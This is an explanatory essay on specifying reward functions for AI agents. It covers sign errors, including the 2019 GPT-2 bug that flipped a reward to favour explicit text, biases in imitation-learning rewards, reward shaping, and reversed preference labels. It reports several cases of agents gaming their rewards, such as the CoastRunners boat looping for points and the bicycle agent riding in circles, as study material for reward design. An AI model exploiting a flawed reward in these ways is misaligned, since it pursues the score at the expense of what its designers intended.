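# Specifying reward functions for AI agents: why the sign and the intent are hard to check formally

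## What is a reward function, and what would make one correct?

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what an AI agent does. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the agent to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. Designers score the results instead of specifying the right actions, and the agent finds the actions by trial and error. If the score favours the wrong thing, a capable agent will pursue the wrong thing. Anyone can inspect the reward function, since it is mathematics or code, but it is hard to check against what the designers want because their intent is in their heads.

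### Agents, rewards and returns

At each step, the agent picks an action and its environment moves from one state to another, which may depend partly on chance. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In *STARC*, a paper on comparing reward functions, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) write the reward as R(s, a, s′), a number that depends on the state, the action and the next state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards. Often a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead shrinks to about a third of its original size. A policy's value is its return averaged over chance, and a policy with the highest value is optimal.

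A robot starts in cell 0 of a row of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, with a cup of coffee for somebody at a desk in cell 3. At each step it can move to a neighbouring cell or wait. The run ends when the robot arrives, or after 20 steps if it has not. Each step earns a reward c, which the designer picks, and arrival earns 10 more, without discounting. Arriving at step T therefore returns 10 + cT, and never arriving returns 20c. With c = −1, the quickest delivery takes three steps and returns 7, arriving at step 20 returns −10, and never arriving returns −20, so the optimal policy is to go straight to the desk. Designers routinely use such step penalties. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a textbook, gives the example of a maze in which a reward of −1 per time step encourages the agent to find the shortest path.

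The coffee reward is a handwritten formula, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Designers may then train a reward model, a neural network that learns from human judgements and supplies the reward. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip this way. People compared pairs of videos hundreds of times, each time choosing the one that looked more like a backflip. Rewards can also come from automatic checks, such as a program that runs an agent's code against a set of tests and gives a reward if the tests pass. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists human annotations, labels from other AI systems and programmatic verifiers as what developers use to build rewards today.

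### Intent, specification and implementation

A reward from any source involves an intent, a specification and an implementation, which are easy to confuse. The intent is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. Here, they want the person at the desk to get coffee, soon, and in the cup. The specification is the written statement of the objective, here "−1 a step and 10 on arrival". The implementation is the code that computes those numbers and trains the agent on them. These levels are harder to separate in a reward model. The written part consists of the raters' instructions and comparisons, which the network applies only approximately to new cases. A test suite is both specification and implementation, because the same lines of code define the requirement and check it. The intent is still separate from both the reward model and the test suite.

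Rudner and Toner draw a similar distinction with a robot that carries a mug. Their "ideal specification" is what the designer wants (move the mug promptly and break nothing), and their "design specification" is the formula, which might reward distance from other objects and penalise slowness. They call the resulting behaviour the "revealed specification". Behaviour can go wrong because the formula is wrong, because the code departs from the formula, or because training never found a good policy. Checking the reward itself therefore requires looking at the code separately.

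Engineers distinguish between verification and validation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as justifying or guaranteeing that a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"). It defines validation as ensuring that the specification and the final system meet the needs of the user, developer or society ("did I build the right system?"). For rewards, verification compares the implementation with the specification, and validation compares the specification with the intent.

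Only verification can end in a proof. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) give the form of a verification theorem about an agent as "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the theorem holds, the agent may behave undesirably, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong ψ, from a standard textbook, is a vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible, and does so by dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again. Nobody can prove that ψ is the right requirement, because the proof would need a formal statement of "desirable" to compare it with, and none exists. Any such statement would be another specification, which would itself need to be checked.

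A sign error can enter when the designer writes the specification or when a programmer implements it. If the designer writes "each step: 1", meaning it as a cost, the specification itself rewards delay, and verification will pass any code that follows it. If the specification correctly says −1 but the programmer subtracts it, every step earns a point, and verification against the specification can find the fault. Both errors are easy to make because sign conventions differ. As Rudner and Toner note, rewards are meant to be maximised, whereas losses and costs are meant to be minimised, so a quantity moved from one setting to the other without a change of sign reverses its meaning. Experts make this mistake too. In 2019, a code change at OpenAI reversed the reward of the language model GPT-2.

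A specification gap, by contrast, can arise only between intent and specification. If the designer wants the coffee to stay in the cup but the formula has no term for spills, code that implements the formula correctly will also ignore spills. Verifying the code against the formula can't reveal that omission. If the formula has the term and the programmer leaves it out, that is an implementation error, which verification can catch.

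### Low regret, or expectations met

Validation needs an account of what it means for a specification to match an intent. On the usual account, the intent is itself a reward function that nobody has written down. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, the true reward expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes and is too complex to codify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy for it. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume that designers could state their preferences as a program, given enough time. Until designers have spent that time, they are uncertain which program it would be, and the paper calls this specification uncertainty.

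The regret of a policy is the value, measured by the intended reward R₁, lost by following it instead of the best policy. The written reward R₂ is correct, or correct enough, if the policies that are best by R₂ have low regret by R₁. Skalse and colleagues divide regret by the difference between the best and worst attainable values, which makes it comparable across tasks. In the coffee example, if the intended reward is the one with c = −1, these values are 7 and −20, a difference of 27. A robot that arrives at step 5 has a regret of 2, or about 7% of that range, and a robot that never arrives has a regret of 27, or 100%.

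Some definitions in the literature are stricter. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the intended order of preference. A reward that ranked arrival at step 15 above arrival at step 12, but kept step 3 on top, would be misspecified, even though an agent that found the best policy would do exactly as intended. This strictness has some merit, since training does not always find the best policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking (high reward for unwanted behaviour) as occurring when, for some state and action, the written reward far exceeds the true one. This definition seems too broad, because raising the arrival bonus from 10 to 1,000 would meet it even though the robot would still go straight to the desk.

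A reward function can be right almost everywhere and still be incorrect because of one large overestimate. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) contains a theorem that bounds regret by the quality of the proxy. Under this bound, underestimates do little harm as long as one good option keeps a fair score, but a single large overestimate can be enough for high regret, because an agent that maximises the proxy will choose the overestimated option.

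Marklund and colleagues object that regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best achievable value, not whether it does harm. A robot that delivers at step 12 falls well short of the best but is still useful, while another with the same shortfall might have done damage. They propose comparing an agent first with a baseline, the value attained if nobody deploys it, and counting only performance below that baseline as detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, but the harm is small. To measure the scale of harm, they add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, and measure how far the agent has moved the outcome towards it. Regret is adequate for defining an error in a reward for most purposes, but it does not measure how much the error matters.

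Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, do not assume an intended reward. They start from the user's expectations, each of which limits how often the agent visits certain states. The frequency must be zero for a state to avoid and above zero for a state to reach. Based on their beliefs about the agent and its environment, the user picks a reward under which every policy they think the agent might choose would meet the expectations. Mechergui and Sreedharan call such a reward "human-sufficient". It is misspecified if at least one optimal policy in the actual environment violates an expectation. Correctness has no degrees under this definition. If the user expects only that the coffee reaches cell 3, a delivery at step 12 meets the expectation as fully as one at step 3.

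On this account, a user with mistaken beliefs may have no correct reward to choose. Suppose an agent can press one of two switches, after which the run ends. One switch leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user has them the wrong way round. Mechergui and Sreedharan let the reward depend on the state and the action, so any reward here consists of two numbers, one for each switch. If the switch the user believes is safe has the higher number, the agent presses it and ends in the unsafe state. If the other switch has the higher number, the agent ends up safe, but the user's beliefs would lead them to reject that reward as wrong. If the numbers are equal, the reward is still not correct, because pressing the unsafe switch is among the best policies.

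The argument is sound, but it depends on rewarding the press of a switch. The form R(s, a, s′) also lets the designer reward the end state, and then a single reward, 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, works both in the world as the user imagines it and in the real one. The user will expect the agent to press the wrong switch, but the agent will still reach the safe state. The coffee robot has the same protection because its bonus is for arriving, whichever command the user thinks will get it there. Mistaken beliefs can still make a reward wrong. Users leave out behavior they think is impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table, and the reward then has no term to discourage it. Mechergui and Sreedharan set coding errors aside, so their definition doesn't cover a sign that changes between the paper and the program.

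### Goals that fit no reward

The regret account needs an intended reward to exist, and it is a fair question whether one always does. The reward hypothesis, which *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a thesis, credits to the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Michael Littman, is that it does: every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for this to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a probability distribution over histories, and they prefer one policy to another if its prospects are eventually always the better ones. They then prove that a reward of the standard form can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

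- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a gamble between A and C is at least as good as a gamble at the same odds between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some odds make a gamble between A and C exactly as good as B.
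- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, and does nothing else.

The first four axioms are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical axioms of rational choice, and they yield a utility u for whole histories. A reward could already be defined as the change in u at each step, but computing it might require remembering the entire history so far. The fifth axiom removes that requirement by giving u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where t·h is the history h with step t in front. The reward r then depends only on the present step, and the literature calls it a Markov reward. The theorem also covers the case in which the preferences belong to a designer who observes more than the agent does.

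Ordinary goals can break these axioms. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms whatever it does, with options a and b in each, and the designer wants it to choose different options in the two rooms but doesn't care which goes where. Since a-then-b must earn more than a-then-a, the reward in the second room must be higher for b than for a. But b-then-a must also earn more than b-then-b, which requires the opposite. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the general result that for some divisions of policies into acceptable and unacceptable, no Markov reward ranks all the acceptable ones above all the others. Bowling and colleagues trace failures of this kind to the fifth axiom. They can be fixed by adding information to the state, which in this example is the robot's choice in the previous room.

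Constraints on averages are harder to handle. Suppose the designer wants coffee as early as possible, provided that the robot spills it in no more than 10% of runs. Policy A arrives at step 6 and spills in 10% of runs, policy B arrives at step 3 and spills in 15%, and policy C arrives at step 8 and never spills. A is better than B, because B breaks the limit. If a fair coin toss decides between A and C, the robot arrives at step 7 on average and spills in 5% of runs. If the toss is between B and C, it arrives at step 5.5 on average and spills in 7.5%. Both mixtures are within the limit and the one with B is faster, so the preference has reversed, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues make this argument with a small abstract example, and show that such goals can also violate continuity. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025)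 extends the argument to animals, whose drives often set a minimum to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise.

No R₁ exists for a goal like this, so there is no regret to calculate. A designer can still state the limit on spills separately. Abel and Ho list constrained objectives, risk-sensitive objectives and temporal logic formulas among the goal languages that express more than a Markov reward can. But turning the limit into a penalty inside the reward changes the goal, whatever the penalty's size. The plain coffee robot doesn't have this problem. If its designer wants only prompt delivery and considers a delivery worth ten steps of delay, then c = −1 with a bonus of 10 expresses the goal exactly.

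## How does the sign of a reward go wrong?

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training the language model GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a positive, happy tone. A bug reversed the objective, and the model learned to continue every passage, however innocent, with sexually explicit text (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). Most sign errors in a language model's reward produce obvious nonsense, but this bug flipped two signs and the output stayed fluent.

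### Two flips in one bug

For each passage, labellers had picked the best of four continuations, and a reward model had learned from their choices to score any continuation. Labellers were instructed to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was, so such text got the lowest scores. The bug came from a refactor, a rewrite of code that is meant to leave its behaviour unchanged. Training then pushed GPT-2 towards whatever the reward model scored lowest. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only once it had finished. They remark that a labeller with the power to stop the run could have prevented the outcome.

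The reward in this kind of training has two parts:

R = r − b log(p/p₀)

Here r is the reward model's score for a continuation, p is the probability that the model in training gives that continuation, and p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it. Averaged over the model's output, log(p/p₀) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far that output has moved from the starting model's. Researchers therefore call the second term the KL penalty, and b sets its weight. The penalty is needed because a reward model that scores tone is a poor measure of grammar. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on an automatic sentiment score without the penalty, it wrote strings of cheerful adverbs. For the happy continuations, they adjusted b during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats (units of natural logarithm). At that level, a typical continuation is about 22,000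 times as likely under the trained model as under the original.

Suppose a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the whole of R. The result, −r + b log(p/p₀), pays the model for low scores and also for leaving natural language behind. Ziegler and colleagues say that flipping the reward would usually give incoherent text for this reason. But their bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty as well. If the penalty's sign changes inside the formula and the whole is then negated, the outcome is

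−(r + b log(p/p₀)) = −r − b log(p/p₀)

The penalty has changed sign twice, so it works as before, but the score has changed sign only once. Training on this reward produces fluent text with the worst possible ratings, as the researchers found. This explanation fits the paper, but neither the paper nor OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), includes the faulty code. Writer, an Effective Altruism Forum user who posted a video script about the incident, reconstructs the code the same way and thinks that deleting one minus sign could have caused the bug, if the program used the inverted quantity in both the penalty and the total.

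A small example shows how much the second flip matters. Suppose b = 0.5 and the model can write only three continuations, one kind, one rude and one gibberish. With a working KL penalty, the best policy gives each continuation a probability proportional to p₀ exp(r/b), so a score of 1 multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, and a score of −1 divides them by the same number.

| Continuation | p₀ | r | Correct reward: probability after training | Only r flipped: probability after training | All of R negated: return from always writing it |
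|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 0.60 | 1 | 98.6% | 2.7% | −0.74 |
| Rude | 0.39 | −1 | 1.2% | 96.9% | 1.47 |
| Gibberish | 0.01 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.30 |

Training with the correct reward makes the model kind about 99% of the time. The two flips together negate only r, which makes the model rude about 97% of the time and leaves gibberish as rare as it was under the correct reward. Negating all of R rewards the model for moving away from p₀, so the best policy writes the same continuation every time. That continuation is gibberish because it was the least likely under the starting model, with a probability of 0.01, and always writing it earns 0.5 × log(1/0.01) ≈ 2.30 for moving away from p₀.

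In an example this small, a model that learns in small steps would never find the higher return. At the start of training p equals p₀, so the KL term is zero and only −r affects the updates. The model would drift to the rude continuation and stay there. Real text offers far more ways to leave the starting distribution. GPT-2 wrote 24 tokens for each continuation, from a vocabulary of 50,257, and nearly all strings of that length are gibberish. Their log(1/p₀) averages at least 260 nats, which even at b = 0.1 is worth 26 points, whereas Ziegler and colleagues scaled r to have a variance of 1. The automatic adjustment of b would make matters worse. It raises b when the divergence is above target, which is the right response when b multiplies a penalty, but with the sign reversed it increases the reward for drifting further.

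### Minus signs in pairs

Training software usually minimises a loss, so a reward has to be negated before it can be used. For the coffee robot, a programmer might store the delay as a penalty of 1 per step. The reward subtracts the penalty, the loss is minus the reward, and the optimiser moves against the gradient of the loss. Training discourages delay because these three minus signs are an odd number, so one missing or extra minus sign would make it encourage delay instead.

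Nobody can tell from one line of such a program whether its sign is right. If one programmer stores the cost as −1 instead of 1 and another adds it to the reward instead of subtracting it, the two changes cancel and the robot behaves exactly as before. But if somebody later mistakes one of those lines for an error and corrects it alone, the cost becomes a reward. This can easily happen during a refactor, when programmers tidy up lines that look odd.

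Copying a published formula can also introduce a sign error. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) presents the standard procedure for language models with a loss to minimise for the reward model and, a few lines later, an objective to maximise for the policy. Both are correct, but only the loss needs a minus sign. The GPT-2 paper omits that sign from its formula for the reward model's loss.

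Sometimes the convention changes within one paper. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) train agents to imitate an expert using a discriminator, a classifier whose output D is between 0 and 1. Their formula for training the classifier makes D high for the agent's behaviour and low for the expert's, but their reward formulas give more reward for a high D, which makes sense only if a high D means expert-like behaviour. Anyone who copied both into code would reward the agent for behaving unlike the expert.

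A reward with several terms can also have the wrong sign on just one of them. The coffee robot's reward has two terms, and the table lists the returns for all four combinations of their signs.

| Each step | Arrival | Arrive at step 3 | Arrive at step 20 | Never arrive | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +10 | 7 | −10 | −20 | Go straight to the desk |
| +1 | +10 | 13 | 30 | 20 | Arrive at the last moment |
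| −1 | −10 | −13 | −30 | −20 | Go straight to the desk |
| +1 | −10 | −7 | 10 | 20 | Never arrive |

If both signs are wrong, the robot never delivers the coffee, and someone will notice. If only the step reward has the wrong sign, the robot wanders and delivers the coffee only at step 20, because this earns 30, compared with 13 for a quick delivery and 20 for no delivery. The coffee arrives in every run, so a designer who checks only for delivery will see no problem. Under the intended reward, this policy scores 17 points below the best policy, which is 63% of the 27-point gap between the best and worst policies.

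In the row with the reversed bonus, the error doesn't change what the robot does. It loses 10 points on arrival, but it also loses a point per step until it arrives, so going straight to the desk is still its best option. Watching the robot wouldn't reveal the mistake. The mistake would show in its behavior if the designer later added another way to end a run, such as a charging dock one step from the start. Docking immediately returns −1, which is worse than the 7 for a quick delivery under the correct reward but better than the −13 under the faulty one, so the robot with the faulty reward would dock instead of delivering. Whether a wrong sign affects behavior therefore depends on the environment as well as the formula.

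### Constants and the end of a run

Changing the step reward from −1 to +1 adds 2 to the reward for every step. This doesn't affect how policies rank if all runs have the same length. If the coffee run always lasted 20 steps, with the robot standing at the desk after delivery, the change would add 40 to every policy's return. But when arrival ends the run, the change adds 2 only for each step up to arrival, so a delivery at step 3 gains 6 and one at step 20 gains 40.

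The sign of a step reward has meaning only relative to what the agent receives after the run ends. That amount is zero by convention, though hardly anyone writes it down. If ordinary steps earn more than zero, the agent gains by prolonging the run, and if they earn less, it gains by ending the run sooner.

This problem can arise even when the designer doesn't write a constant into the reward. Kostrikov and colleagues found it in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which rewards an agent for steps that a discriminator mistakes for an expert's. Suppose the discriminator's output, D, is near 1 for expert-like steps. Two common choices of reward are then −log(1 − D) and log D. Both rise with D, so they rank steps the same way, but they have opposite signs. Since −log(1 − D) is never negative, the agent can gain reward at every step it stays in the run, even if it imitates the expert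 badly. With log D, which is never positive, each step is penalized even if the imitation is good.

In one example, a task has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A slower agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, then to 2 again and on to the goal. It earns almost nothing for the backward step, which the expert never takes, but it collects the reward for moving from 1 to 2 twice. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route has the higher return only if that reward is below about 2% of the reward for the step into the goal. A fully trained discriminator would set it at 63% of the goal step's reward, so the agent gets a higher return by looping than by copying the expert.

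In one experiment, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so that it learned nothing and −log(1 − D) gave the same positive reward for every step. They used this reward to train an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns a bonus for staying up. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrations directly. An agent's score on such a task therefore does not show that the discriminator has learned a useful reward. The same formula failed on tasks where the agent had to finish quickly. A simulated robot arm did not learn to reach a block, or push one block against another, in as few frames as possible, even from 600 human demonstrations.

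A reward that can take either sign can still teach an agent to end the run early. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a related method, uses log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for steps that look more like the expert's than the agent's. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's steps from the expert's, so nearly every step earns a negative reward, and Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learn to end the run early. The effective constant thus changes during training, and an agent may learn bad behaviour from it before the reward improves.

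*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* replaces the implicit zero reward after a run ends with a learned one. When a run ends, the agent enters an absorbing state, an artificial state that it never leaves, and the discriminator learns a reward for that state as it does for any other. If the expert finishes quickly, the discriminator scores the absorbing state as expert-like and the agent keeps earning reward there, so it gains nothing by delaying. With this change, the robot arm learned both tasks.

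*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two faults survival bias and termination bias, and points out that the remedy has a weakness when a task can end in several ways and only some count as success. In the version by Kostrikov and colleagues, the absorbing state records only that the episode has ended, so a robot that has delivered its coffee and one that has fallen down the stairs receive the same reward from then on. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) adds that the method turns a finite task into an endless one and needs extra code around the environment. Despite these drawbacks, the remedy addresses the right problem, because choosing between −log(1 − D) and log D by hand requires the designer to know already whether finishing quickly is desirable, which imitation was supposed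 to make unnecessary.

### Bonuses for progress

Designers often add rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal that it would otherwise have to find by chance. This practice is called reward shaping. In its best-known failure, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer, and it learned to ride in circles. The agent earned points while riding towards the goal and lost none while riding away, so each lap increased its total reward, as FF (2021) explains in a set of study notes, *Reward Shaping*. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) point out that a bonus for staying upright could lead to the same behaviour if turning towards the goal carries a risk of falling.

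The coffee robot's reward can go wrong in the same way. If we add 3 points to its correct reward for every step towards the desk, with no added penalty for steps away, going straight there returns 16. But a step back followed by a step forward loses 2 points and earns 3, a net gain of 1. The robot has time to do this eight times before delivering at step 19, for a return of 24. Every sign in this reward is correct, but it lacks a negative term for moving away from the desk.

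Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer chooses a potential Φ, any function that assigns a number to each state, and adds to the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses over a run. The potential of each state in the middle appears twice, once with a plus sign on the way in and once with a minus sign on the way out, and the two cancel. What remains is γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state), where T is the number of steps. The route between them makes no difference, so laps earn nothing. For the coffee robot, let Φ be −3 times the distance to the desk, without discounting. Every step towards the desk earns 3 and every step away costs 3. Going straight there still returns 16, while pacing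 to and fro until step 19 returns 0.

If a run times out one cell short of the desk, its final potential is −3 instead of 0, so the shaping widens the gap between arriving and timing out by 3 points. That does no harm here because arriving was already better. To be safe in every task, the designer has to give all endings the same potential, normally zero.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an addition to the reward is not a difference of potentials, it can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment than the set-up assumes. This explains why adding a constant is safe in some tasks but not in others. At γ = 0.9, a potential of −20 in every state gives an addition of 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2 per step, so a constant of 2 is safe in a task that never ends. In a task that ends, the final state has potential zero, so the formula requires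 an addition of 20 on the last step, where the constant adds only 2. The missing 18 is the discounted value of receiving 2 per step for ever after, which an absorbing state with a reward of 2 would supply.

With potential-based shaping, a designer who wants to add a helpful bonus can use algebra to check that it preserves the optimal policies. But it preserves only the policies that were already optimal under the original reward. If that reward has the wrong sign, shaping keeps the wrong policy optimal and may help the agent find it sooner.

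### Rewards relative to a group

Language models mostly receive one reward for a whole response, so adding a constant to the reward doesn't encourage extra steps. Many current training methods also cancel the constant by subtracting an average. Dr.GRPO, a variant of the widely used Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each, and subtracts the group's mean score to get each response's advantage. Ono and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the sign of the advantage alone determines whether an update makes that response more or less likely, if the effects of the other responses in the group are ignored.

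A positive reward can make a behaviour less likely. If three responses score 1, 2 and 6, their mean is 3 and their advantages (reward minus mean) are −2, −1 and 3, so training makes the first two responses less likely even though their rewards are positive. With scores of −1, −2 and −6, training makes the first two more likely even though their rewards are negative. A reader of the code who sees "+1 for a polite answer" can't conclude that training will encourage politeness, because it won't if all the other answers in the group score 2.

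One wrong score can also flip the sign of the other responses' advantages. Suppose three responses deserve scores of 5, 4 and 0. The mean is 3, so their advantages are 2, 1 and −3. If the reward model gives the last response 9 instead of 0, the mean rises to 6 and the advantages become −1, −2 and 3. All three now have the wrong sign, even though the reward model scored the two good responses correctly.

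Ono and colleagues assume that flipped advantages of this sort often cause reward hacking, and they measure how easily each sign could flip. Their measure is the certified sign-preservation radius, the smallest change to the reward model's parameters that would reverse the sign of a response's advantage. Computing it for all parameters takes too much memory, so they consider only the last layer of the reward model. That layer takes a list of features h that the network has extracted from the response and forms a weighted sum of them, w·h, plus a constant. When the method subtracts the group's mean, the constant drops out, and the advantage of response j is w·(hⱼ − h̄), where h̄ is the average of the features over the group. Changing the weights by an amount of size τ can move this by at most τ times the length of hⱼ − h̄. The sign is therefore safe up to

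Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖

where Aⱼ is the advantage. A response with a small advantage and unusual features has a small radius, and its sign deserves little trust.

Their training method, SignCert-PO, builds on this by multiplying each advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, where Δⱼ is the response's radius and ε is a tolerance reset for each batch. Take two responses with an advantage of 0.6, one at a distance of 1 from the group's average features and the other at a distance of 3. Their radii are 0.6 and 0.2. At ε = 0.3, the method multiplies the first advantage by 0.5 and the second by −0.5, so the update makes the second response less likely even though the reward model scored it above average. Ono and colleagues describe the method as giving fragile responses less weight, but they don't stop the weight at zero, so the method trains against the reward model on the most fragile ones.

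Testing SignCert-PO required a measure of the true quality of responses, so a stronger model stood in for human judges. It labelled the data for training the reward model, then compared the trained policies' answers with reference answers written by people. The tasks were summarising posts and following instructions. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of six combinations of task and model. Its lead was widest with the smallest model, Pythia 1B, which won 60% of comparisons on summaries, against 21% with Dr.GRPO and 47% with the best of the other methods. With the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, its lead on summaries was only 91% to 90%. With the 1.5-billion version, SignCert-PO came third at 66%, behind a method that reached 78%.

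They also measured sign errors directly, as the share of responses whose advantage had different signs under the reward model and the stronger model. This share grew during training under Dr.GRPO and stayed substantially lower under SignCert-PO. This is the paper's best evidence that signs are related to the improvement. It doesn't establish that flipped signs are the main cause of reward hacking, because a method that keeps the policy near familiar text would reduce both sign errors and hacking. The researchers also used the same stronger model to choose each method's settings and to judge the outcome, and several of the results for competing methods come from a single run. When they made the KL penalty very small, SignCert-PO collapsed as Dr.GRPO did.

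A large radius shows that a small error in the reward model would not change the sign of the advantage, but it is not evidence that the sign is correct. The radius depends on the size of the advantage and not on its sign, so reversing the sign of every weight in the last layer leaves all the radii unchanged. If someone had applied this measure to GPT-2's reversed reward model scores in 2019, the explicit continuations would have had the same radii as under the correct reward.

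### Reversed labels

A reward model can also learn the wrong sign from its data. Each training example is usually a pair of responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and training raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. If a labeller clicks on the wrong response, that example trains the model to score the worse response higher, even if the code is correct.

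Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, estimated how common this is in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the difference over the ten models. This average, which they called the preference strength, was negative for about 25% of the training pairs. On average, the models scored the rejected response higher in those pairs, even though they had trained on the label. In one such pair, somebody asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen answer is "That's a tough one", and the rejected answer is a paragraph of sensible advice.

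As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. Among the 500 pairs with the lowest preference strength, GPT-4 agreed with the human label only 16% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance. Most of these labels were therefore the reverse of GPT-4's choices. Agreement was 54% where the strength was near zero and 96% among the 500 pairs with the highest strength. They then trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the data, ordered by preference strength. Training on the two lowest tenths harmed accuracy on held-out pairs, the next two tenths produced models with an accuracy of about 50%, and the rest improved accuracy.

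A quarter is probably too high an estimate of plain mistakes. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge and may share preferences with the ten reward models, and people often disagree about which answer is better. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. In the GPT-2 project, two authors choosing independently among four continuations picked the same one about 60% of the time, and two labellers did so about 38% of the time, where random choice would give 25%. Some of the pairs with negative strength will record a labeller's sincere minority opinion.

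Whether reversed labels flip the sign of the learned reward depends on which answers they affect. Suppose 90% of labellers would prefer a clear answer to a vague one, and a quarter of all labels are reversed at random. Then 70% of the labels still favour the clear answer, and a reward model that fits them will rank it higher, though by a smaller margin. But if the reversals are concentrated on one kind of answer, for instance because hurried labellers choose the shorter one whenever a topic is technical, most labels for that kind may be wrong. The reward model will then learn the wrong sign for those answers and the right sign for the rest.

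Wang and colleagues correct the labels that their vote marks as wrong and soften those of ambiguous pairs. They report steadier training and better final models. Such a vote can find reversed labels only when they are a minority. If a script swapped the chosen and rejected columns throughout the dataset, all ten models would learn the reversed order, and the preference strengths would look just as normal.

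## How can a reward with the right sign still miss the intent?

The coffee robot's reward of −1 a step and 10 on arrival has both signs right, but it has no penalty for spilling. Suppose the robot spills the coffee half the time when it goes straight to the desk in 3 steps, and never when it pauses before each move and arrives in 6. If the designer thinks a spill makes the delivery worthless, each spill should subtract 10 points. A quick run is then worth 7 − 5 = 2 on average, and a careful run is worth 4. The written reward gives the quick run 7 and the careful run 4, so the robot goes straight to the desk.

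### Causes of a gap

The gap here comes from an outcome that the designer left out of the reward. Adding a term for that outcome closes the gap only if its weight is also right. With a penalty of 5 per spill, hurrying returns 7 − 2.5 = 4.5, which still beats the careful run. A penalty of any size has the right sign, but it must be above 6 to change what the robot does.

A weight can also be too large, even when it looks small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that gets a reward of M for reaching a goal and can pass through an intermediate state that is useful only as a means of reaching it. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the designer also gives a reward of M/20 for each step in the intermediate state, the agent gets more reward per step by staying there forever than by going on to the goal.

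Designers often can't easily measure what they want, so they reward something they can measure. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case. CoastRunners is a boat-racing game whose score comes from hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent they trained found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players. The sign was right, because hitting targets is a reasonable thing to reward in this race.

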